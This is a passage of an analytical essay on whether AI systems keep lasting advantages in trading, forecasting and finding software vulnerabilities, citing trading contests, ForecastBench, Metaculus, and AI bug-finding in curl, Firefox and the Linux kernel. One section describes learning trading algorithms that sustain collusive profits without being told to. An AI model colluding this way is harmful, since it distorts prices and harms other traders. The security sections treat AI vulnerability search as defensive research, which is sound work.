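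The same firm does far less well with strategies that can absorb outside money. Medallion gained 76% in 2018, while two of the firm's funds for outside investors gained 8.5% and 3.2%. By mid-April 2020, after the crash at the start of the pandemic, Medallion was up 24% for the year and three outside funds were down between 7% and 9%, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020). The outside funds, which generally hold positions for longer, have good years too. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that two of them were up 12.3% and 22.4% for 2026 by the end of October. But the one that was up 12.3% had gained only 2.34% in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Taub's *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (2025). The firm's talent and computers are presumably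 much the same across its funds, so the gap suggests that returns depend on how much money a strategy has to absorb as well as on ability.

Medallion's record is imperfect evidence. The annual returns became public through a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent* (Bawa, 2026) notes that Renaissance's July 2026 filing lists none of the fund as independently valued, compared with 99% for the funds that take outside money. Medallion is also a poor guide to what a typical skilled trader can expect, because people discuss it for being the most successful fund of its kind. Still, a US Senate panel separately reported in 2014 that 60 option contracts with two banks had earned the fund about $34.2 billion, according to Financial Advisor. A limited strategy can evidently still make its owners very rich, and an AI system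 with a similar edge could presumably earn billions, though not unlimited sums.

Medallion's profits lasted much longer than Grossman and Stiglitz's model would suggest, because the model assumes that anyone can buy the same information at the same price, and Medallion's rivals could not. Harvey attributes this partly to low staff turnover, since people who change jobs take ideas with them. Renaissance has also gone to court to protect its methods. Harvey still expects competitors with better data and machine learning to work out the fund's algorithms eventually, and their trades would then start to remove the profits.

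## How AI systems have fared as traders and forecasters

Renaissance's specialists built Medallion's algorithms purely for trading. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose, but they can read financial news and place orders, so researchers can test whether general ability gives them an advantage in markets.

### Trading tests

AI models did not beat the market in the most careful recent test. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) replayed three periods of the US stock market to six small and mid-sized models, which could trade the shares of 56 large companies every fifth trading day. Between 2 January and 11 November 2026, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 12.1%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. A simple rule that bought shares with rising prices returned 19.0%.

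The models kept much of their money in cash, so their raw returns do not show how well they picked shares. Wang therefore calculated alpha, the return left after subtracting what a portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks. Across 91 runs covering 2020, 2022 and 2026, no alpha differed significantly from zero. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The models' trades also did about as well as trades in a random share from the same sector on the same day.

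All five models that traded regularly favoured shares with positive headlines, but these headlines had almost no relation to the following week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, or gave them headlines about the wrong companies, their results did not clearly change.

Wang also shows how easily a test can produce a false edge. One rule bought shares after good earnings headlines and sold short after bad ones. It seemed to gain 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, because many headlines had come out after that day's market close. When the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade. Memory can also inflate a model's results. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly named the direction of 75% of sampled share-price movements from 2022, a year its training data covered.

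Live contests avoid both problems because the outcomes aren't known yet. Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, gave eight leading models $10,000 each in four two-week contests on US technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that models tend to mistime trades, bet the wrong amounts and trade too often. The best result came from a Grok model that made 158 trades, while a Qwen model with the same instructions made 1,418.

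An earlier Alpha Arena season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen turned its $10,000 into $12,231 and DeepSeek made a small profit, but the other four models lost between 42% and 59%. In a six-week live test in 2026, described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, a Qwen model again came first, gaining nearly 10%, and DeepSeek came last, losing 15.1%.

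AI systems have traded well in some tests. Miller (2026), in *AI Models Compete in Stock Picking Contest with Surprising Outcomes*, reports that ChatGPT gained 72.4% in a contest with virtual money between late November 2025 and June 2026, while the S&P 500 gained about 11.3%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that AI agents often did better than buying and holding the same asset. But one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22%, depending on which language model it used.

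General ability is a poor guide to which model will trade well. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had models trade US shares and prediction-market contracts, and found that models with higher scores on LMArena, a popular chatbot ranking, did not necessarily get better results.

### How long a record has to be

Most of these contests are too short to reveal skill. In Wang's test, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

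For a typical run in that test, one year of daily returns gives an alpha with a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, and a result usually counts as significant when it is at least twice its standard error. A trader whose true alpha is 5% a year therefore needs

years = (2 × 7.2 ÷ 5)² ≈ 8.3

to have an even chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the record has to last about 16 years. With a true alpha of 10%, the figures are about two years and four. A two-week contest would give an even chance only to a trader with an alpha of about 73% a year, and a trader who borrows heavily would need even more because the returns would vary more.

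Contests with many entrants also tend to produce a winner by luck. If eight models each had a 20% chance of making money, and their results were independent, at least one would make money 83% of the time. The blogger Jim Moran tracked 11 AI trading contests. ThinkAdvisor reports that each contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them.

Scoring individual trades shows sooner whether a trader has an edge, because luck averages out over many trades, as it does over Medallion's millions. Wang scored 9,101 decisions by how the chosen share performed against the index over the next five trading days. The average was −0.10%, with a confidence interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. A large edge is therefore unlikely, at least for these models and these shares.

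No fund run entirely by a language model appears to have published an audited record close to the necessary length. The strongest claims come from company founders. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes meeting one founder who reported beating the stock market by 25%. Another said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, where people bet on future events. Alexander believes both accounts but acknowledges that the first could be luck.

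The absence of a public record is weak evidence that no such fund succeeds. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge. He also wrote that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Public contests probably include too many weak strategies, because anyone with a strong one has a reason to keep it private.

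### An edge that shrank

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, asked GPT-4 whether each headline was good, bad or neutral news for a company's share price. The headlines were about 4,123 US companies and ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended. On about 90% of days, a portfolio based on its answers matched the direction of the market's first reaction. Nobody could have traded on that, since the price had already moved. But prices tended to keep drifting the same way for another day or two, and a strategy that bought on good news and sold short on bad news would have earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

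This is consistent with Wang's result because the drift was strongest for small companies and bad news, while Wang's models could trade only large companies and could not sell short. Lopez-Lira and Tang also say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from the drift.

The strategy became less profitable over time. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by how much the return varies, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this "suggestive evidence" that prices reflected news better as more investors adopted language models.

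The timing fits only partly, because ChatGPT became public at the end of November 2022 and the largest fall came before most investors could have used it. The first Sharpe ratio is also very uncertain, with a margin of error of about 4 in either direction, because it was measured over only one quarter. The later decline is what one would expect if traders were using up the edge, but other changes in the market could also explain it.

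### When many traders use similar models

If many traders rely on similar models, they may buy the same shares at the same time, a pattern called crowding. Their combined orders then raise the price they all pay. The five active models in Wang's test came from three companies, yet all tended to pick the shares with the most positive news.

Similar models also tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose that 100 traders each estimate what a share is worth. If their errors are independent and equally large on average, the error in their average estimate will typically be a tenth as large as one trader's. If the correlation between any two traders' errors is instead 0.5, the error in the average will be about 71% as large as one trader's. Accurate calculations afterward won't reduce it. The shared error ends up in the price, and a trader who reasons differently can profit from it, like the people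 in the road experiment who took the road the AI agents avoided.

Crowding could make crashes worse. In Wang's replay of 2020, the models held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Their sales could not affect the replayed prices, but in a real market where many investors used such models, selling on that scale would presumably have pushed prices down further.

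Models do not always behave alike, though. Azhang told Bloomberg, in a report carried by ThinkAdvisor, that in Alpha Arena Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini would bet on falling ones and Qwen would borrow heavily. The amount of crowding will depend on how many different models and instructions traders use.

### Collusion without instructions

Traders who behave alike can also end up helping each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated financial markets with AI traders that learned by trial and error. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), these traders could sustain collusive profits, which affected how well prices reflected information.

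Two traders can both earn more if each buys less than they would when competing. Suppose both know a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1. If they compete, each does best by buying about 3,333 shares. The price rises by $6.67, and each earns about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price rises by $5 and each earns $12,500.

Each trader has an incentive to cheat. If one keeps to 2,500 shares, the other can earn about $14,100 by buying 3,750, which is $1,600 more than it would earn by holding back. But if the first trader responds by competing from then on, the cheater earns about $1,400 less in every later round than if both had held back. Holding back is therefore more profitable if both expect to meet at least a few more times. Algorithms that try different order sizes and keep those that earn the most over time could learn to hold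 back without communicating.

Researchers test for this kind of collusion by forcing one algorithm to undercut the others. If the others retaliate and all of them later return to high prices, they have probably learned to punish undercutting. Most of this research concerns sellers who set prices for goods. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), for instance, learning algorithms in a simulated market charged more than the competitive price without being told to.

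In the example, both traders know exactly what the share is worth whether they compete or collude. The extra $1,400 comes entirely from weaker competition, and the price reflects half of their news instead of two-thirds. AI traders can therefore gain by changing how a market behaves as well as by predicting it. But a third trader with the same news could buy freely and take much of the profit. Simulations in which a few algorithms trade with each other repeatedly probably overstate how easily collusion would last in a large market that anyone can enter.

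### A prediction about forecasting

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that human limitations matter greatly in chess but in only a few real-world tasks. They expected much of the error in forecasting to be "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and they thought trained people were already close to the limit of accuracy.

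Professional forecasters and AI bots nearly tied in the newest tournament result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that luck could easily explain (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

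Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the best ten did. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that teams of the best two to ten bots got fairly similar results, but much larger teams did clearly worse as weaker bots joined.

ForecastBench, a continually updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The first results, published in *ForecastBench* (2024), showed that expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions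 taken from prediction markets, where AI had previously lagged.

Progress has been faster than some well-known forecasters expected. The election forecaster Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In August 2026, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reversed his earlier view that language models could not compete. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he noted that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and that bots held five of the top ten places.

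Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. Bots have matched people in these tests without meaningfully outperforming them, and the tests cover many subjects besides geopolitics. Their explanation is harder to judge. Bots' scores should level off near the human level if people are already close to the limit, and keep rising if they are not. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is happening. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the answer should be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

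Even if its accuracy were limited, AI would still have advantages in speed and cost. One system Alexander tried answered a difficult question in five minutes for $8, while a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Speed also helps explain how a bot could make large profits on Kalshi without forecasting better than the best people. A person may need hours to find and analyse one mispriced market, while a bot can bet on hundreds every week. But the founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million did not expect to repeat it, because the AI had already made the easiest profits and similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

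### The critics' case

The strongest public criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, under severe time pressure and without working in teams. AI systems have been answering different questions since then, and the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this comparison between superforecasters and AI systems becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

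Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Half the overall score comes from questions based on data series, such as interest rates and temperatures, where computers have an obvious advantage. On the market questions, systems may see the current market price, and some seem to copy it. GPT-4.5's answers had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how much the systems add to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price unchanged. After a correction for the number of entries tested, none demonstrably beat copying the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it exactly would have scored 70.9.

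These objections weaken the claim of parity on ForecastBench more than they weaken the overall case. The near-tie in the Metaculus tournaments does not depend on an old human baseline, because professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season. The organisers also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

Dominus's result is more informative about markets. A market price already combines the work of many forecasters, so a system can match excellent individuals and still find little to correct in the price. Similarly, AI reportedly did as well as the market, but no better, when the Financial Times tested it on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions.

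### Questions that a forecast can affect

Some benchmark questions concern outcomes that no forecast can change, such as next month's temperature in a city. Others concern outcomes that depend on people's decisions. In spring 2026, for example, Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March. An influential enough forecast might affect either outcome. But Tesla doesn't change production because of a bot's answer in a tournament, so the outcome is the same whether or not the bot publishes its forecast.

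These benchmarks therefore measure how well AI predicts events without influencing them, even when a forecast could influence them in other circumstances. Share prices are a partial exception, since a forecast can move them once someone with enough money trades on it, but the benchmark scores only the forecast.

A forecaster whose answers can affect the outcome has to know what would happen under different answers or actions. AI seems to be weaker at this. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told Alexander that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, though they expected gradual improvement.

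Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and whatever made it bad might persist after the election. A forecast that a weak economy will follow a Democratic victory could then be accurate even though the victory had no effect on the economy.

Researchers at the institute are studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again, which is impossible with a real election. This should show how much worse AI systems are at forecasting what an action would cause than at forecasting what will happen, although a game may respond much more simply than a society does.

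### What stronger systems might change

The trading results probably understate what the best current systems could do. Wang tested small and mid-sized models with a simple weekly routine, and Moran told Bloomberg that the same AI agents should perform better inside a hedge fund with private research and faster trading. The forecasting results may also soon be out of date. Alexander notes that human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one.

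A near-tie with people does not show how much better a much stronger system could do. In poker, researchers can calculate the limit, which is set by the value of the game, but nobody has calculated the smallest possible error for forecasts of elections or share prices. A stronger system might find information that today's forecasters miss, just as GPT-4 found information in headlines that weaker models read badly. How much it could earn from that information would depend partly on how many rivals had a similar system.

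Results from small trading accounts and forecasting tournaments also don't establish how well an AI system would do if it traded billions of dollars, or if governments and companies changed their plans in response to its forecasts. An account with $10,000 can buy shares in large companies without noticeably moving their prices, and a tournament bot can publish a forecast that nobody acts on.

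## Whether the supply of software flaws runs out

A trading edge shrinks gradually as people use it, but a developer can remove a software flaw completely. If a program contains a finite number of flaws, developers with good enough tools might eventually fix them all, leaving attackers with nothing to find.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break its security, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Public counts usually rely on CVE numbers, which identify entries in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. The counts rose steeply in 2026 as AI tools spread. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Only 208 of the June total were Microsoft's own, so the months may not be strictly comparable. The rise could mean that defenders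 are using up a limited supply of flaws, or that the supply is much larger than anyone knew.

### Mozilla's claim

In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

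The argument is mainly about cost. Developers have long used automatic methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing reaches some parts of a browser better than others, and experts found many of the remaining flaws by reading the code. That work was slow, and few people could do it. An attacker could pay for months of it to find a single flaw, which might be enough, but no defender could afford to search the whole browser that way. Mozilla therefore considered it unrealistic to stop every attack and tried to make attacks very expensive.

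Mozilla now thinks that AI is removing the attackers' advantage. It has found no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos cannot, so defenders can search cheaply wherever attackers could search at great expense. It also has not seen a flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover kinds of flaws beyond human understanding. Developers build Firefox in modules so that people can work out whether each part is correct.

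Mozilla cautions in a footnote that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding their flaws may grow at least as fast as the tools improve. Mozilla considers it essential that people can still understand the code of browsers and operating systems.

Every program has a finite number of flaws, but that does little to show they will run out. There may be far more than anyone can find, and Firefox's developers keep changing the code. Mozilla's claim holds only if its tools can find the kinds of flaws that remain, and find them faster than new code adds more.

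### What an empty search shows

Even if defenders did find every flaw, they might not know it. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, compares the problem to fishing in a murky lake, an image he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake. Someone who has stopped catching fish may have emptied the lake, or may need a different pole, a net or an underwater drone. Searching a program exhaustively would mean checking every state it can reach, which is usually impractical. (A mathematical proof can avoid this, but only for the properties that someone has specified.)

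Saxe also argues that some flaws can't be found from the code alone. Suppose a hospital allows only doctors who are US citizens to see patients' records, but its program also lets in nurse practitioners who are US citizens. If the rule isn't written in the program, an AI reading the code can't tell that anything is wrong unless it also knows what the software is for and who should have access. Sometimes the hospital hasn't decided, and a person has to choose the rule before anyone can check whether the program breaks it. A dishonest nurse practitioner could misuse the records without knowing what the rule is or whether the hospital has one.

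Other flaws can be recognized without such knowledge. A memory error, for example, lets an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that should be out of reach, which is wrong whatever the program is for. Saxe expects AI to find and fix many of these with little human help, and thinks defenders could make flaws in widely used software quite hard to find. He and Mozilla agree that searching is worthwhile, but disagree about whether it can ever finish and how much safer people would be if it did, since many damaging attacks trick people into giving up their passwords.

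### An older dispute

Researchers debated whether software runs out of flaws long before AI could search code. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla found no clear sign in public records that software was running out of vulnerabilities. Rescorla argued that if the supply is very large, fixing one flaw does little good, because attackers would probably never have found that particular one.

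Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which covers seven and a half years of the operating system OpenBSD. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since the start. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, which suggests that the flaws were running out. But the first half of them took more than two and a half years to surface, and OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security.

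Rescorla's argument depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year. At that rate, an attacker with ten secret vulnerabilities would lose about one in the first two years. Defenders could fix hundreds of flaws without fixing most of the attacker's.

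All of these studies concern flaws that people found, mostly by hand. If attackers and defenders now use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws more often, and each fix would then be more likely to remove a flaw that attackers had also found.

### New flaws and fixes

Whether flaws run out depends on how fast developers add them as well as on how fast anyone finds them. Suppose that the developers of a program accidentally add 20 flaws a month, and that each month they find and fix a quarter of the flaws present at the start. If there are 200 flaws, they fix 50 and add 20, so the total falls. If there are 40, they fix 10 and add 20, so it rises. The total settles at 80, because a quarter of 80 is 20. In general,

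flaws remaining = new flaws per month ÷ share found per month.

If a better tool doubles the share from a quarter to a half, the total falls to 40:

| Month with the better tool | Flaws at the start | Found and fixed | Added | Flaws at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Long run | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The developers find 40 flaws in the first month and then fewer each month, until they are back to the 20 a month they found before they had the tool. Any better tool should therefore produce a surge of discoveries followed by a decline, even if many flaws remain. In the long run, the monthly count shows only how many flaws the developers are adding.

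Each fix removes a flaw permanently, but changes to the program keep adding new ones. Even if a tool found every flaw in each monthly search, developers would add 20 more before the next. The total would fall to zero only if they stopped adding flaws. If they did, but still found only a quarter of the remaining flaws each month, the original 80 would shrink to two or three within a year.

Halving the number of flaws may not help much against an attacker who needs only one. Suppose an attacker's search has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. With 80 flaws in the program, the attacker has a 98% chance of finding at least one. With 40, the chance is still 87%. It falls to 40% with ten flaws and 23% with five. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last flaws, so it matters a lot whether defenders can remove nearly all of them.

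Developers can also reduce the number of flaws they add. If they used AI to catch half of their new flaws before release, the total would halve, as it does when they find existing flaws twice as fast. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET suggests in the WeLiveSecurity article that this could eventually make new software almost free of flaws, though he says his optimism may be misplaced.

The example assumes that the tools can find every kind of flaw. Suppose instead that four of each month's 20 new flaws are of a kind that no existing tool can detect. The number of detectable flaws levels off at 64, but the undetectable ones accumulate at 48 a year. After ten years there are 480 of them, and no one can tell from the monthly counts. When someone builds a tool that can detect them, it finds a large number at once.

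### Estimating how many are left

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many flaws a program has. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and a second finds 30, including 12 (30%) of the first 40. If the second search also found 30% of all the program's flaws, there are about 100 in total. Together the searches found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

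This assumes that the searches are independent, but searches by two AI tools may not be. If there are another 100 flaws that neither tool can detect, the search results are the same and the estimate is still 100, when the true total is 200. The estimate is also too low, though by less, if both tools find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, because the large overlap makes the total look small. If the tools specialise in different kinds of flaw, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

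The method also requires both searches to examine the same version of the program. If developers fix the first 40 flaws before the second search starts, the second search can't find any of them again, so there is no overlap to measure. In that case, the total can be estimated from the drop in flaws found. If the first search finds 40 flaws and an identical search after the fixes finds 30, a quarter fewer, then the first search probably found a quarter of the total, which would be 160. This estimate requires the two searches to be equally good, but in 2026 the tools improved so quickly that later searches often found more than earlier ones had.

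### A year of searching curl

The most informative record of 2026 comes from curl, a free program and code library that other software uses to transfer data over networks. It has roughly 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed accounts of its vulnerabilities. Very few people used to find them. By late August 2022, four people had sent all 15 of the reports curl had received that year, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had sent 60%, according to *Increased CVE activity in curl?* (2022).

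In May 2026, Stenberg described the first search of curl with Mythos in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos examined about 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg wrote that new flaws in curl were slowly becoming harder to find but had not run out.

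Stenberg's public statement that a search had found almost nothing attracted more people to search. Aisle, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, says his post "unleashed a wave of research" and many new reports. In June, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, including one that was 25 years old, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*.

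On 24 August, Stenberg reported that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed nothing. Only three vulnerabilities were pending for the next release. Aisle then ran its own system and had sent 29 reports by the next day. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that curl's team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, replied that he was seeing the same pattern in the kernel.

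Fort works for Aisle and presents this as a six-to-zero victory over the leading AI laboratories. The six vulnerabilities are real, since curl's own team decided what to accept, but the comparison favours whoever searches last. Developers had already fixed the flaws that the earlier tools could find, so only flaws those tools had missed were left. The result shows that the tools miss different flaws, but not which tool would find more in code that nobody had searched.

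In October, *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credited the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person had found in curl. It linked to a post by Aisle whose title gives the total from a single audit as 24. Fixes for 18 of those were released that day, and the other six are presumably the ones from August. If so, one company found 24 vulnerabilities in code where two leading tools had just found none.

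The same October release fixed a much more serious flaw, which Luna Tong of Anthropic had reported on 15 September using the company's new OSS Scanner. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) describes it as one of the worst in curl for a long time. While a program was uploading a file, a malicious server could make curl keep using memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run its own code on the user's computer. Stenberg thought this would be very hard in practice, because the upload had to be about the right size and the attacker had to know details of the victim's system. A crash was the most likely result. Anthropic's tools had produced an empty list about three weeks before they found this high-severity flaw.

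In November, curl received the results of a full scan by OSS Scanner, which reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg still considered the reports good overall because 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, although they tended to misclassify bugs as vulnerabilities.

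Other numbers suggest that curl is not close to running out of flaws, despite the figure of five out of 45. The project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in June, ten in early September and 22 in October. Stenberg (2026) reported in *Daniel's week* that another 18 were waiting for the December release by 14 November, and put the total for 2026 at 81 so far. By comparison, curl had published 188 in its entire history up to May.

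Stenberg estimates that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of the 81, so most of the others don't fit Saxe's standard example of an easy flaw. Many concern when curl should trust a certificate, send a cookie or reuse a connection. AI can check some of these against published standards, but it also needs information about what curl guarantees its users, as the three mistaken reports in May showed.

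### Whether the flaws are getting less serious

Perhaps defenders have already found the dangerous flaws and are now finding trivial ones. Curl offers some support for this. On 2 September, 18 of the 21 newest entries in *CVEs*, the project's public list, had low severity and three had medium. Stenberg also writes that AI tools now report strange combinations of options that hardly anyone would use.

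The high-severity flaw in October, curl's first since 2023, is a reason for caution. Such flaws are too rare for anyone to tell from a few months whether they are becoming rarer. A long run of minor findings is normal whether or not a serious flaw remains.

Curl's standards have also changed. Because of the number of reports, its developers have gradually raised the bar for calling a flaw a low-severity vulnerability, and now treat more of the unlikely ones as ordinary bugs. This lowers the share of reports they confirm, even if the code and the tools stay the same, and partly explains why they confirmed only 11% of November's reports. They classed 80% of that month's reports as ordinary bugs, up from an earlier average of about 43%.

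The flaws found in Firefox show no decline in severity. Mozilla rated 14 of the first 22 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models found there as high severity, or 64%. It gave the same rating to 180 of the 271 in April, or 66%, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A high rating can mean that visiting a web page is enough to trigger the flaw.

### Firefox and the Linux kernel

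AI's first large group of Firefox findings came early in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Fourteen were high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Mythos, a stronger model, then found 271. Firefox typically received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, but 423 in April 2026.

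In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 previously unreported vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated them high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought. Severity ratings therefore partly reflect how hard someone has tried to exploit a flaw.

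The 81 flaws show that seven months of intensive searching had not rid Firefox of flaws. They do not refute Mozilla, which had said in April only that defenders were beginning to be able to find everything. If most of the 81 were already in the code in April, Mythos missed them, and Mozilla was too optimistic about what one model could find. If most arrived later, Mozilla has to prevent new flaws or find them sooner.

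Mozilla warns against reading too much into the totals. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves. Mozilla used to group memory errors it found internally under one number, but now publishes a separate advisory for each. That change alone would make Firefox look less secure when judged by the totals.

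Mozilla got some of its best results by removing a whole category of attack. Researchers had sometimes escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates each website from the rest of the computer, by altering the templates from which the browser builds its internal objects. Mozilla made the templates unchangeable by default instead of continuing to fix these flaws one at a time. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. A change like this also protects against flaws nobody has found, so it does not depend on a complete search.

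The number of flaws found in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers and phones, depends heavily on the models and methods used to search for them. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described a project with undergraduate students. A newspaper had reported that Mythos found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel, and the team used that number as a benchmark. Using older GPT models, the students found about 300. They attributed the difference to Mythos's workflow, the series of steps in which it searches and checks, and built similar workflows for their own models, which raised the total to about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, the total reached about 1,000, and the team could no longer keep up with reporting them.

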